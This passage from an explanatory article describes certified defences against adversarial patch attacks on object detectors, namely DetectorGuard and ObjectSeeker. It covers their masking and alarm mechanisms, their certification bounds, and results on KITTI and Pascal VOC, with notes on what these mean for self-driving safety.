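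2. A window slides over these features and adds up the evidence for each class. The network replaces negative evidence with zero, so a patch can erase evidence for an object but cannot count against the evidence from elsewhere.
3. A threshold turns the result into a map of places that contain an object of any class.
4. The system removes every part of the map that falls inside one of the object detector's boxes.
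5. If a large enough cluster remains, something is there that the object detector missed, and the system raises an alarm.

If the object detector reports a box where the map is empty, the system accepts the box. The second network misses many objects even without an attack, and this rule stops those misses from harming normal operation.

To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal place a patch of a given size at every permitted position and set all the features it touches to zero, the most harmful change a hiding attack can make. If the remaining evidence always forms a large enough cluster, the system will either detect at least part of the object or raise an alarm under any such patch, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

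Xiang and Mittal tested the system on the driving dataset KITTI, with YOLOv4 as the object detector and one patch of 32 × 32 pixels in images of 224 × 740. They could certify 30.6% of objects against patches far from the object, 10.9% against patches close to it and 2.1% against patches on it. Patches on the object are the most realistic model of a patterned shirt or a sticker on a sign. Many objects in these images are no larger than the patch, and larger ones are easier to certify. A pedestrian close to the car, who appears larger in the image, should therefore be certified more often than these averages suggest.

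The system raised a false alarm on 1.7% of clean KITTI images, which at 30 frames a second is about one every two seconds. It took about 101 milliseconds per image on a single GPU, compared with 56 for YOLOv4 alone.

### ObjectSeeker's half-image masks

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) obtained stronger guarantees by running the object detector on masked copies of the image. It divides the image with 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines and, for each line, blacks out one side and then the other, which produces 120 copies. A single patch of any shape lies entirely on one side of at least some of the lines, so some copies do not contain it. If enough of the object remains in one of those copies, the object detector finds it.

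The system must then merge many duplicate boxes, and an attacker could exploit this step by creating a false box that absorbs the correct one. ObjectSeeker discards a box from a masked copy only if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box from the full image. Let m be the area of the masked copy's box, u the part of that area outside the real object, and o the object's area. Whatever the attacker does, some final box covers more than

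(0.6 · m − u) / o

of the object. If a masked box has an area of 60 and lies entirely within an object of area 100, the guaranteed share is 36%. If 40 of the 60 lie outside the object, the result is negative and there is no guarantee.

The next table compares the share of objects each system can certify in the Pascal VOC photographs. The patch is a square covering 1% of the image, and the object detector is YOLOR.

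| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 58.9% |
| Close to the object | 25.1% | 46.7% |
| On the object | 12.0% | 18.0% |

The guarantee behind ObjectSeeker's figures also covers the class label, while DetectorGuard's does not. Both count an object as protected if a box overlaps any part of it. A box around a pedestrian's foot would satisfy the guarantee, but it could give the planner the wrong size and position for the person.

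ObjectSeeker repairs the output and doesn't raise an alarm when it is attacked. A developer could add an alarm for objects that appear only in the masked copies, but the study does not measure how often it would go off on clean images. The main obstacle is the time the many extra passes take, as the test on the AGX Xavier showed.

Both guarantees assume a single patch. They hold for any pixel values inside it, so they cover anything a printer could produce under any lighting. But several stickers on one sign count as several patches, unless the certified patch is large enough to cover them all. Xiang and colleagues extended ObjectSeeker to two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, by combining masks in pairs. They tested this on 200 photographs, checking only a sample of the possible patch positions, and certified 51.7% of objects against patches far from them and 5.1% against patches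 on them.

The certificates also come from test images in which a person has marked every object. A car on the road has no such markings, so it cannot determine whether the pedestrian ahead is among the 18%. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the related problem of certification for patched inputs after deployment.
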